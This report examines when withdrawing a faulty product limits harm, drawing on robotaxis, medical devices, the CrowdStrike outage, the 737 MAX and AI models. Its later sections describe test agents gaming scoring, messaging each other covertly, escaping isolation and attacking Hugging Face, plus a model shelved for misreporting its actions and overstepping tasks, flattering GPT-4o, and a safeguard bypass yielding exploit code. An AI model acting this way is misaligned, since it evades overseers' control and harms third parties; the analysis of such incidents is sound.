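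Manufacturers changed their products anyway. According to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, which draws on research by Galasso and Luo, patent applications for radiation safety rose by more than 100 per cent, relative to other technologies in the same field, between 2005–09 and 2010–15. Manufacturers added dose displays and alarms for excessive doses. Although doctors had mostly wanted sharper and faster images before the accidents, manufacturers also revived a slower method of building images that could cut the dose by up to 80 or 90 per cent in some uses.

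The patents are good evidence that informed buyers can push makers to do more than regulators require, and the makers never had to withdraw the scanners. However, patents measure effort rather than injuries prevented. The pressure also began only after the hospital had been giving overdoses for a year. Newspapers mattered as much as the market, since The New York Times alone published more than 20 articles on such accidents in two years.

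### What incident reports can establish

Surgical robots have a much larger record of incidents. In 2016 Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013 and counted 10,624 events involving robotic surgery, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Nearly all the robots were under a surgeon's direct control, so the figures are weak evidence of how an autonomous robot would fail.

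The figures do not show how many of those people the robots harmed. A report of a death during robotic surgery does not prove that the robot caused it, and many reports contain too little detail to decide. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, but individual surgeons mostly report voluntarily, so an unknown number of incidents never reach the database. The reports also do not include the number of operations that went well, so a rising count could mean worse robots, more surgery or more diligent reporting.

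Such reports are better for finding out that a kind of failure exists than for measuring how common it is. If ten hospitals each see one broken instrument, each may assume it was bad luck, but someone who reads all ten reports can see a defect. Regulators therefore have a reason to collect the reports even if the totals are unreliable.

### Withdrawals that remove too much

The assumption that users have an alternative seems safe for robotaxis, since a stranded passenger can call a taxi or take a bus, but it was not safe for medical implants in the 1990s. After the jaw implant maker Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer for its implants. DuPont then refused to sell materials for any permanent implant, and several other large suppliers left the market. The shortage affected pacemakers and heart valves as well as jaw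 implants.

Galasso and Luo estimate that patenting of implants fell about 35 per cent below the level it would have reached if it had kept pace with patenting of other medical devices. Some of the lost inventions might have been dangerous, but patients probably lost useful ones too. Suppliers could not easily tell a careful implant maker from a careless one, and implants earned them little compared with their other business, so it was cheaper to leave the implant market entirely.

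A regulator can be more precise. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let the company continue supervised testing and let Waymo continue operating. The state could do this because it knew which company's cars had failed and roughly how.

### Which premises need a regulator

Two of the premises are fairly reliable for a local failure. The owner of a robotaxi fleet can stop every car, and a hospital can switch off a robot. Riders and patients also usually have an alternative, unless the product has already displaced it. It is less certain that little harm will occur before withdrawal. That premise held for Cruise but failed for the patients in Los Angeles, because nobody noticed the overdoses as they happened and more patients received them.

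In medicine, the weakest assumptions are that someone will notice the harm and trace it to its cause. Cruise traced the harm quickly, and the weak point was the response, because the people who knew the facts had reasons not to publicise them and the people at risk were not the company's customers. A regulator can help with all of these problems by requiring reports, demanding recordings, publishing investigations and suspending permits. Cummings argues that companies "should not be left to police themselves", and the Cruise case supports her. She also warns that American agencies employ too few people who understand the technology. Such an agency may struggle to judge a company's explanation of its own software.

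Access to evidence may therefore matter as much as the power to order a withdrawal. Without the video, NHTSA would have had to judge the crash from a written report that left out the dragging, even if it had been able to suspend Cruise's cars.

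## Why withdrawal fails when the harm is systemic

California could take 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits because 950 cars with a rare fault were unlikely to hurt anyone else in that time. A regulator would not have three weeks to act if the fault were more common and the fleet much larger. The other premises of the withdrawal argument can also fail at scale, some of them even when the regulator has plenty of time.

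### Damage potential and fleet size

The damage potential of a failing weapon, the harm it can do before someone stops it, depends partly on how fast it acts, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Scharre compares several weapons that attack enemy radars and could all use the same targeting software. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself when it hits a radar. A hypothetical autonomous drone could attack several radars in one mission. If the software mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, all three weapons would have the same fault, but the drone could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

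Robotaxis and surgical robots have no ammunition to run out of, so they can keep doing harm until someone stops them. A rough estimate of that harm is:

Expected harm = units × harm per operating hour × operating hours before the stop

Suppose a fault causes one serious injury per 10,000 operating hours, and each unit runs for ten hours a day. If ten days pass before anyone detects the fault and stops the units, each unit runs for 100 hours with the fault. The table compares this with a stop after one hour of operation.

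| Units | Expected injuries per day | Stop after ten days | Stop after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

The faster stop cuts the expected harm by 99 per cent in every row. With five units this hardly matters, because there would probably have been no injury anyway, but with 100,000 units it spares about 990 people.

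The table is unfair to large fleets in one respect, because they reveal faults sooner. Suppose nobody suspects the product until it has injured five people. Five units would take about 1,000 days to do that, while 100,000 units would take half an hour. Five people get hurt in both cases, so up to that point the size of the fleet makes no difference to the total. It matters during the delay that follows, while doctors wait for test results, engineers look for the cause and officials decide what to do. Expected harm is then:

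5 + (units × harm per operating hour × operating hours of delay)

If the delay lasts ten days, the total is about 5 for the small fleet and 1,005 for the large one. If it lasts one hour, the large fleet's total falls to 15.

Much of this delay doesn't shrink as the fleet grows. Even experts who are already watching a failing system can need hours to understand it. Scharre recounts that the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had some 2,000 alarms in 1979, but the indicator for one crucial valve was broken. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the valve was stuck open.

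To stop a large fleet within an hour, an operator would probably need a rule that halts the units before anyone knows the cause of the problem. Such a rule would sometimes halt a fleet that was working properly, and a sudden halt can itself block city streets, as happened when robotaxis stalled in San Francisco.

Even an immediate response comes too late if every unit fails at the same moment. When eight F-22 fighter jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. According to Scharre, this nearly caused the loss of the aircraft. Because the jets failed together, nobody could have grounded the other seven after seeing the first fail.

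### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024 CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update to Falcon within 78 minutes, but the disruption still spread around the world. Falcon is a security program that monitors computers for signs of an attack and can act on what it finds. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Smaller updates add new threats for the program to look for, and CrowdStrike released these without the same stages so that it could respond quickly.

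At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released one of the smaller updates with faulty data. A bug in the company's checking software let the data through. CrowdStrike had also relied on tests from March and on the success of earlier updates of the same type. On customers' computers, the faulty data made Falcon read memory outside its permitted range, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, and computers that connected after that were unaffected.

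By then about 8.5 million devices had the problem, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking.

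Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes but did not restart the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again at every startup before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that on 24 July the number of Windows copies of Falcon online was a little over 97 per cent of the number before the update. The figure reached about 99 per cent on 29 July, ten days after the outage, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) notes that it normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week.

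When a failure leaves something broken, an estimate of damage potential therefore needs to include both how long the fault keeps reaching new victims and how long each victim takes to recover. CrowdStrike could control the first but had much less influence over the second.

A staged release would have helped more than a faster withdrawal. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed. After the outage, the company promised to start staging such updates. However, staging leaves computers that receive an update later exposed to new attacks for longer.

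### What happened to CrowdStrike's business

Most of CrowdStrike's customers stayed after the outage. CrowdStrike (2024) reported annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, of $3.86 billion at the end of July 2024, up 32 per cent on the year before, but 12 days after the outage was too soon for many contracts to have ended. A year later, CrowdStrike (2025) reported $4.66 billion, up 20 per cent. In June 2025, the company reported gross retention, the share of existing subscription revenue that it kept, of 97 per cent, which CrowdStrike (2025) called "sustained".

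The outage may have slowed the company's growth. The company added about $0.8 billion of recurring revenue in the following year, compared with roughly $0.94 billion in the year before, though these figures don't show how much of the slowdown the outage caused. The slowdown didn't last, and recurring revenue had risen to $6.26 billion by 31 October 2026, according to *CrowdStrike Aktie*, a German report for investors. With its results for that quarter, the company announced an agreement to buy Zscaler, another security company, for about $43.9 billion in shares, according to TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa*.

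Customers may have had good reasons to stay. CrowdStrike had withdrawn the faulty update and promised better testing. Switching to a competitor takes work, and the competitor could make a similar mistake. Staying therefore doesn't prove that buyers were careless or badly informed. But CrowdStrike kept nearly all its customers after causing a worldwide disruption, so the threat of losing customers is a fairly weak safeguard.

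### The 2010 flash crash

CrowdStrike at least knew which update to withdraw. When American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010, the program at fault was much harder to identify.

According to a joint report by the two federal market regulators, an investment company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts that afternoon, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large American companies. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster, even though there were few new buyers. The company sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. It had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many by other methods.

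The price stopped falling after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. That gave buyers time to return.

The selling program followed its user's instructions, which might have done little harm in a calmer market, though it could be called defective for ignoring the price. The high-speed programs also did what their owners wanted, and removing any one of them would have left many others. Nearly five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he never meant to carry out, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. A remedy that required finding the responsible product first would have been delayed for years and might have removed the wrong one.

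Regulators mostly changed the market instead. They introduced automatic pauses in trading for any share whose price moves too far too quickly, no matter which program is responsible. The pauses have to be in place before a crash starts. Askell and colleagues warn that slow, reactive regulation may be inadequate for "ultrafast extreme events" such as flash crashes, because AI systems can act much faster than people.

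The same difficulty arises outside finance. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe's example is crime-prediction software. Engineers may remove a bias from the software, but police who already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will still make more arrests there. Withdrawing the software would leave those patrols in place.

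### Why buyers keep the product

Even when everyone knows which product causes harm, its buyers may have little reason to give it up, most simply when the harm falls on other people. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe reports that many of the families fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. The government had chosen the system, and the families could not switch to another provider. In 2020 a court ruled another Dutch fraud-detection system, SyRI, unlawful, so victims may have a legal remedy even if they are not customers, but ending a system's use does not restore the homes they have already lost.

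Askell and colleagues note that a company may take more account of a widespread harm if its own customers are among the victims, though perhaps still not enough. Suppose, for example, that 200,000 people in a city of one million use robotaxis, and each gains $10 a month from them. The robotaxis also delay emergency services, which costs the city $5 million a month, or $5 per resident. Each rider still comes out $5 ahead, but the riders' gains total only $2 million, so the city as a whole loses $3 million a month.

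If harm is proportional to the number of riders, one person who gives up robotaxis reduces it by $25 a month. That is more than the $10 the rider loses, so the city gains. But the $25 is spread over a million residents, so the rider's own share is a small fraction of a cent. A well-informed rider who thinks only of personal costs will keep riding, and so will everyone else. Better information wouldn't change this, though it would help a buyer who is personally at risk from a dangerous product. A charge of $25 a month would change it, as would a limit on the number of cars.

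Companies can face a similar problem. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft's warning that people could use facial recognition to violate privacy or suppress political speech. Safeguards cost money, and a company may not recover that cost if nobody can hold it liable for the misuse. Microsoft therefore called for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards. A company could have self-interested reasons for wanting such a rule, but the rule would also stop competitors from gaining an advantage by skipping safeguards.

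### When one company leaves

If a dangerous product does leave the market, its customers will probably buy something similar. Suppose four robotaxi companies each run 250 cars in a city, all with the same risk per car. One company closes, and the other three expand to replace its cars. The expected number of failures is unchanged. If the other companies' cars are half as risky as those of the company that closes, the city's expected failures fall by 20 per cent. In general, the proportional fall is:

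Company's market share × (company's risk − competitors' risk) ÷ average risk per car before the closure

This formula counts failures one by one. If the main danger is a whole fleet stopping at once, one company's exit can make matters worse. Suppose each fleet is equally likely to stop, stops independently of the others, and does harm that grows with the square of the number of cars. If one of four companies with 250 cars each closes and the other three grow to 333 cars each to replace it, the expected harm rises by about a third, because each remaining fault affects more cars. These assumptions are simple and the increase in a real city could be smaller, but before closing a company, a regulator should at least ask where its customers will go.

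Closing one company is still worthwhile if its cars are much more dangerous than its competitors' cars. Cruise's riders in San Francisco could switch to Waymo, whose cars did not share the fault in Cruise's software. But if the whole class of systems has the same weakness, a regulator has to restrict every company or change the conditions in which their products operate. China restricted every company when it froze robotaxi licences nationwide.

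### When people depend on the product

Restricting every company prevents competitors from replacing a withdrawn system, but it also leaves users without an alternative. Suppose a fault in a widely used surgical robot seriously injures one patient in 1,000, and the maker needs a month to repair it. Hospitals would normally do 10,000 of these operations in that month, so continuing would seriously injure about ten patients. If hospitals stop and no surgeon can do the operation another way, all 10,000 patients have to wait. If a month's wait seriously harms one patient in 200, stopping would harm about 50.

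Now suppose surgeons can treat 90 per cent of the patients by hand, and just as safely. Only 1,000 patients have to wait, five of them come to harm, and stopping is the better choice. Let h be the chance that the fault injures a patient, d the chance that waiting does, and s the share of patients who can get equally safe treatment elsewhere. Withdrawal does less harm than carrying on if:

h > (1 − s)d

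With these figures, stopping is better only if more than 80 per cent of patients have an alternative. The decision therefore depends as much on surgeons' skills as on the robot's fault. If surgeons stop operating by hand because the robots operate well, s falls every year, perhaps without anyone measuring it. Hospitals that could safely have withdrawn a robot in its second year may depend on it too much to withdraw it in its tenth. The same could happen in a city that cuts its bus service as robotaxis spread.

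Critch and Russell compare this kind of dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. In a fictional story, Critch and Russell imagine automated companies that supply nearly everything people need. By the time people are certain that the companies are doing harm, stopping them would leave people short of necessities. Even the best outcome involves decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

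The story shows how dependence could build up, but isn't evidence that it will. Critch and Russell's real examples are the oil and tobacco industries, which were hard to restrict partly because companies interfered with regulation. Such interference is a different obstacle from need, since people could have lived without cigarettes. The withdrawal of suppliers from medical implants in the 1990s is better evidence, because patients needed some of those implants and the suppliers were hard to replace.

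Withdrawal can also be partial. Hospitals could keep the faulty robot for urgent cases and postpone operations that can safely wait, which lowers d for the patients who wait. A regulator could stop new sales while existing users train replacements. Both measures leave some people exposed to the fault, but they may do less harm than withdrawing the system completely or not at all. They work only if the fault does its damage slowly enough to leave time for sorting patients or training staff.

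### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The worldwide grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is the best counterexample to the claim that withdrawal fails at scale. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, followed by European regulators on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Within days, nearly 400 aircraft worldwide had stopped carrying passengers.

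The shared fault was in MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it appeared too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Every aircraft of the model had this design, so it was a common-cause fault that a false reading from an aircraft's own sensor could trigger.

The two aircraft crashed 132 days apart, so the first crash could have served as a warning about the rest of the fleet. If something had triggered MCAS in the whole fleet at once, the way the date line triggered the fault in the F-22s' computers, no regulator could have responded in time. Withdrawal can therefore deal with a fault shared across the world, provided that the failures come one after another.

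Several other conditions helped. One company made the aircraft, and regulators knew who operated each one and could forbid it to fly. Investigators had the authority and the flight recorders to find the cause. Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off in similar ways, which was enough for regulators to act without a complete explanation. Identifying the defect mattered more for deciding when the aircraft could safely return to service, which the US regulator did not allow until November 2020.

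Airlines could also substitute older 737s and Airbus aircraft, although they had to cancel many flights. The MAX was still a small part of the world's fleet. Grounding every short-haul airliner would have been far more disruptive, and regulators would have found it harder to order on the evidence they had in March 2019.

The weak point in this success is the delay after the first crash. In November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to the problem while Boeing worked on new software. In December, the FAA estimated internally that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying, apparently because it expected pilots to cope until the new software was ready.

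Boeing's conduct also made the danger harder to judge. Pilots' manuals had not explained MCAS, and in 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Like Cruise, Boeing knew the most about the fault and had reasons not to draw attention to it. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft and knew Boeing best, was among the last major regulators to ground it. If it had done so after the first crash, the 157 people on the second aircraft would probably have lived.

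The grounding worked because regulators had powers and investigators that few other industries have. Buyers had little to do with it. Passengers often don't know which model they will fly on when they buy a ticket, and airlines had kept using the aircraft between the crashes.

### Conditions under which the claim holds

The claim that withdrawal does not correct systemic failures is too strong as a general rule. Withdrawal often limits the harm even when it can't prevent most of it, as it did for the computers that connected after CrowdStrike removed its update. It fails as the main remedy if at least one of these conditions holds:

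- The units do most of their damage before anyone can stop them. This can happen because they all fail at once, or because a large fleet keeps running during a long investigation.
- Nobody can stop the units already in use. Some AI models, for example, are beyond recall once people have downloaded them.
- The damage continues after the product stops, as it did for the crashed computers and the Dutch families.
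- The harm comes from interactions between products, so that removing any one of them makes little difference.
- The people who could stop the product gain from keeping it, and no regulator has both the evidence and the power to overrule them.
- The products that replace it have the same weakness.
- Too few users have a safe alternative, so stopping the product does more harm than the fault.

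## When many products depend on one AI model

A general-purpose model is an AI model that many companies build their own products on. A fault in it can affect a law firm's research tool, a hospital's note-taking software and a bank's customer service on the same day, even if these businesses share no other component. By contrast, grounding the Boeing 737 MAX removed one kind of aircraft from service in one industry.

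Robotaxis that share a fault tend to have similar accidents, but a fault in a general-purpose model can look different in every product. If an update makes the model overlook the word "not", a law firm may get a wrong summary of a contract while a hospital gets a note listing an allergy the patient doesn't have, and neither has much reason to suspect a common cause.

Suppose 5,000 services each send the same model 2,000 requests a day, and an update makes it answer one request in 10,000 wrongly. The model then gives 1,000 wrong answers a day, but each service gets only about one every five days, which its staff could easily put down to chance. The model's maker handles all the requests, but it often can't tell which answers were wrong because it doesn't know what happened afterward, for example to a patient or a contract.

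### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying models from several makers gives little protection if the models make the same mistakes, as separately written programs often do. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that language models' wrong answers were correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on a much larger scale. They used the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions.

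Kim and colleagues looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because two good models agree whenever both are right. On the leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time, but the models matched 60 per cent of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong answers, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

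Two models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Errors also matched more often when both models were more accurate, even if their companies and designs differed. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. A customer who bought both to spread the risk might have gained almost nothing.

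These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. Unlike the correlation between failures in a fleet, they don't reflect how often both are wrong. Suppose one model checks another's answers on a four-option test, and each gets 10 per cent wrong, independently. Both are wrong on 1 per cent of the questions. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, the check misses one bad answer in every 300 questions, compared with one in about 170 if they match 60 per cent of the time. The check misses more if the same questions are hard for both models.

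Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader gave less accurate models too much credit because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Some of the matching may come from the test questions. A question may have one wrong option that people and models both choose more often than the others. If the answer key contains mistakes, two models that both give the right answer may also count as making the same error, which would affect the most accurate models most. Neither explanation easily accounts for the CV ratings, which showed the same pattern without answer options or a fixed key, though the human ratings used for comparison were subjective.

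### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. One danger is that a single fault can affect all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse on average even without such a fault.

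Suppose two companies each hire one person from a large pool with one outstanding candidate, and a coin toss decides who picks first. An algorithm ranks that candidate first 60 per cent of the time and second 12 per cent of the time. Each company's interviewers pick the candidate only 50 per cent of the time, but they err independently of the algorithm and of each other. If both companies rely on interviewers, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 75 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, the figure is 72 per cent, because the company that picks second has to take the algorithm's second choice.

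Each company would still choose the algorithm. If the other company uses interviewers, switching to the algorithm raises its own chance of getting the candidate from 37.5 to 45 per cent. If the other uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 35 to 36 per cent. Both companies therefore end up with a 36 per cent chance, lower than the 37.5 per cent they would each have if both used interviewers. Like the banks that all diversified in the same way, they do worse together even though each makes a sensible choice.

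Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as training data, will tend to reject the same people. Sharing training data had this effect in their tests, but the results for general-purpose models were mixed and depended on how each user had adapted the model. Companies that build on the same model therefore don't necessarily inherit all of its mistakes.

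Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because some applicants are unsuitable and 20 careful human recruiters would all have rejected them too.

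Two papers dispute how much monoculture matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most a certain kind of hiring market can lose and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that employers could share a system that combines many independent estimates. In its simulations, such a system did slightly better than separate algorithms, and both did better than one ordinary shared algorithm.

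These results concern the everyday quality of decisions, not the danger of a sudden shared fault. Combining estimates also helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and language models' errors can be very similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so on about one question in seven the majority vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

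### Hosted models and published weights

How fully a maker can withdraw a faulty model depends on how it supplied the model. A hosted model runs on computers that the maker or a cloud company controls. Customers send requests to it over the internet, and the maker can change the model or switch it off for every customer at once.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's help or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can take down its download page and offer a corrected version, but it can't find every copy or make anyone update. It therefore can't recall the model, even when everyone agrees that the model is dangerous.

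A provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users excessively. The company began to reverse the update three days later.

Users may not want a model withdrawn, however. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu with almost no warning. Many users objected. Some had built their working routines around the old model, and others described its removal as the loss of a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice and saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

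When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August, it was not correcting a danger, so the episode is weak evidence of how users would react to a safety recall. It does show that customers can push a company to keep a product as well as to drop one. If a flattering model harms a few vulnerable people and pleases many others, the company will probably hear more from the people who like it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

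In June 2026 the US government forced a hosted model off the market worldwide. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyber-security partners. Three days later the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on both, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026) reports that the order barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

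Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, said that in its own tests less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension did little to stop attackers, who could have used other models.

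The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the bypass. It reported that the classifier did so in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer.

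Anthropic's other models stayed available during the suspension, so customers had a weaker substitute, but they didn't know when Fable 5 would return. On 22 June, Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Remains Suspended* (2026) was still advising companies that had built on the model to plan for continued unavailability. When the model returned, McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) warned businesses not to expect everything to work as before.

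The suspension shows that a government can stop a hosted model everywhere almost immediately, which it could not have done if the weights had been published. It is weaker evidence of how much disruption this causes, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for many businesses to come to depend on it.

The order was also less precise than California's suspension of Cruise. The government meant to exclude foreigners but in practice excluded Americans too, because the company could not tell them apart.

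### The attack on Hugging Face

A model can also do damage before anyone outside the company that made it can use it. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models and datasets online. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off.

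OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its test from each other and from the internet. According to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found ways to exchange messages and get online.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the research group Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. OpenAI's technical report states that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded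 four private collections of code.

The timeline combines the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline; tests resume two days later |
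| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reveals an intrusion into the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two intrusions and begins containment |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports all work with the main model's family shut down |
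| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through automated monitoring. OpenAI began containment nine days after the break-in started and took another nine days to shut down the last version. These steps made little difference to Hugging Face by then. METR found that the attack had wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons it could not determine.

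An earlier stop would have been much more useful. By 27 June, staff had linked the suspicious activity to the test and to an earlier message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI said the leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

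METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they said these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI limited the investigation mostly to the week of the attack, and its scope did not include how OpenAI detected and responded to the attack. The account of how OpenAI found and contained its agents therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

### How close the attack came to a systemic failure

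The damage was local, since it fell mainly on one company and was mostly repairable, but it arose in a systemic way. Many agents ran on the same model, met tasks that were probably impossible and shared one poorly isolated system, which makes this a common-cause failure. It then became a cascade, because messages from some agents led others to join in. Sharing a model was not enough on its own to draw agents in, since no more than about 6 per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched ever used the message board.

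The incident was also plausibly a near miss for a systemic failure. Many organisations download models and data from Hugging Face, and if the agents had altered those files, the harm could have spread to businesses with no connection to OpenAI. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agents did replace a trusted file inside OpenAI, but the company found no sign that any other program ran it. There is little evidence that the agents were trying to reach Hugging Face's users, so a wider failure was possible but not imminent.

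OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged much of the behaviour. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though not all of it was part of this attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

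The model that did most of the damage had no customers who could stop using it, because OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI could eventually restrict access to the model because it controlled the weights. The company expects models with published weights to reach similar abilities soon, and nobody will be able to restrict access to those.

Yet published weights also helped the victim, Hugging Face, analyse the attack. It first tried hosted commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers and examined more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Because published weights can't be recalled, users keep the model even when its maker or a government restricts it.

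### Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra before release

Stopping a model before release avoids the problem of dependence. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they missed only the improvements planned for October.

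OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian report, says the model reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber-security risk. It was also the company's first public model to reach the "high" level for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters.

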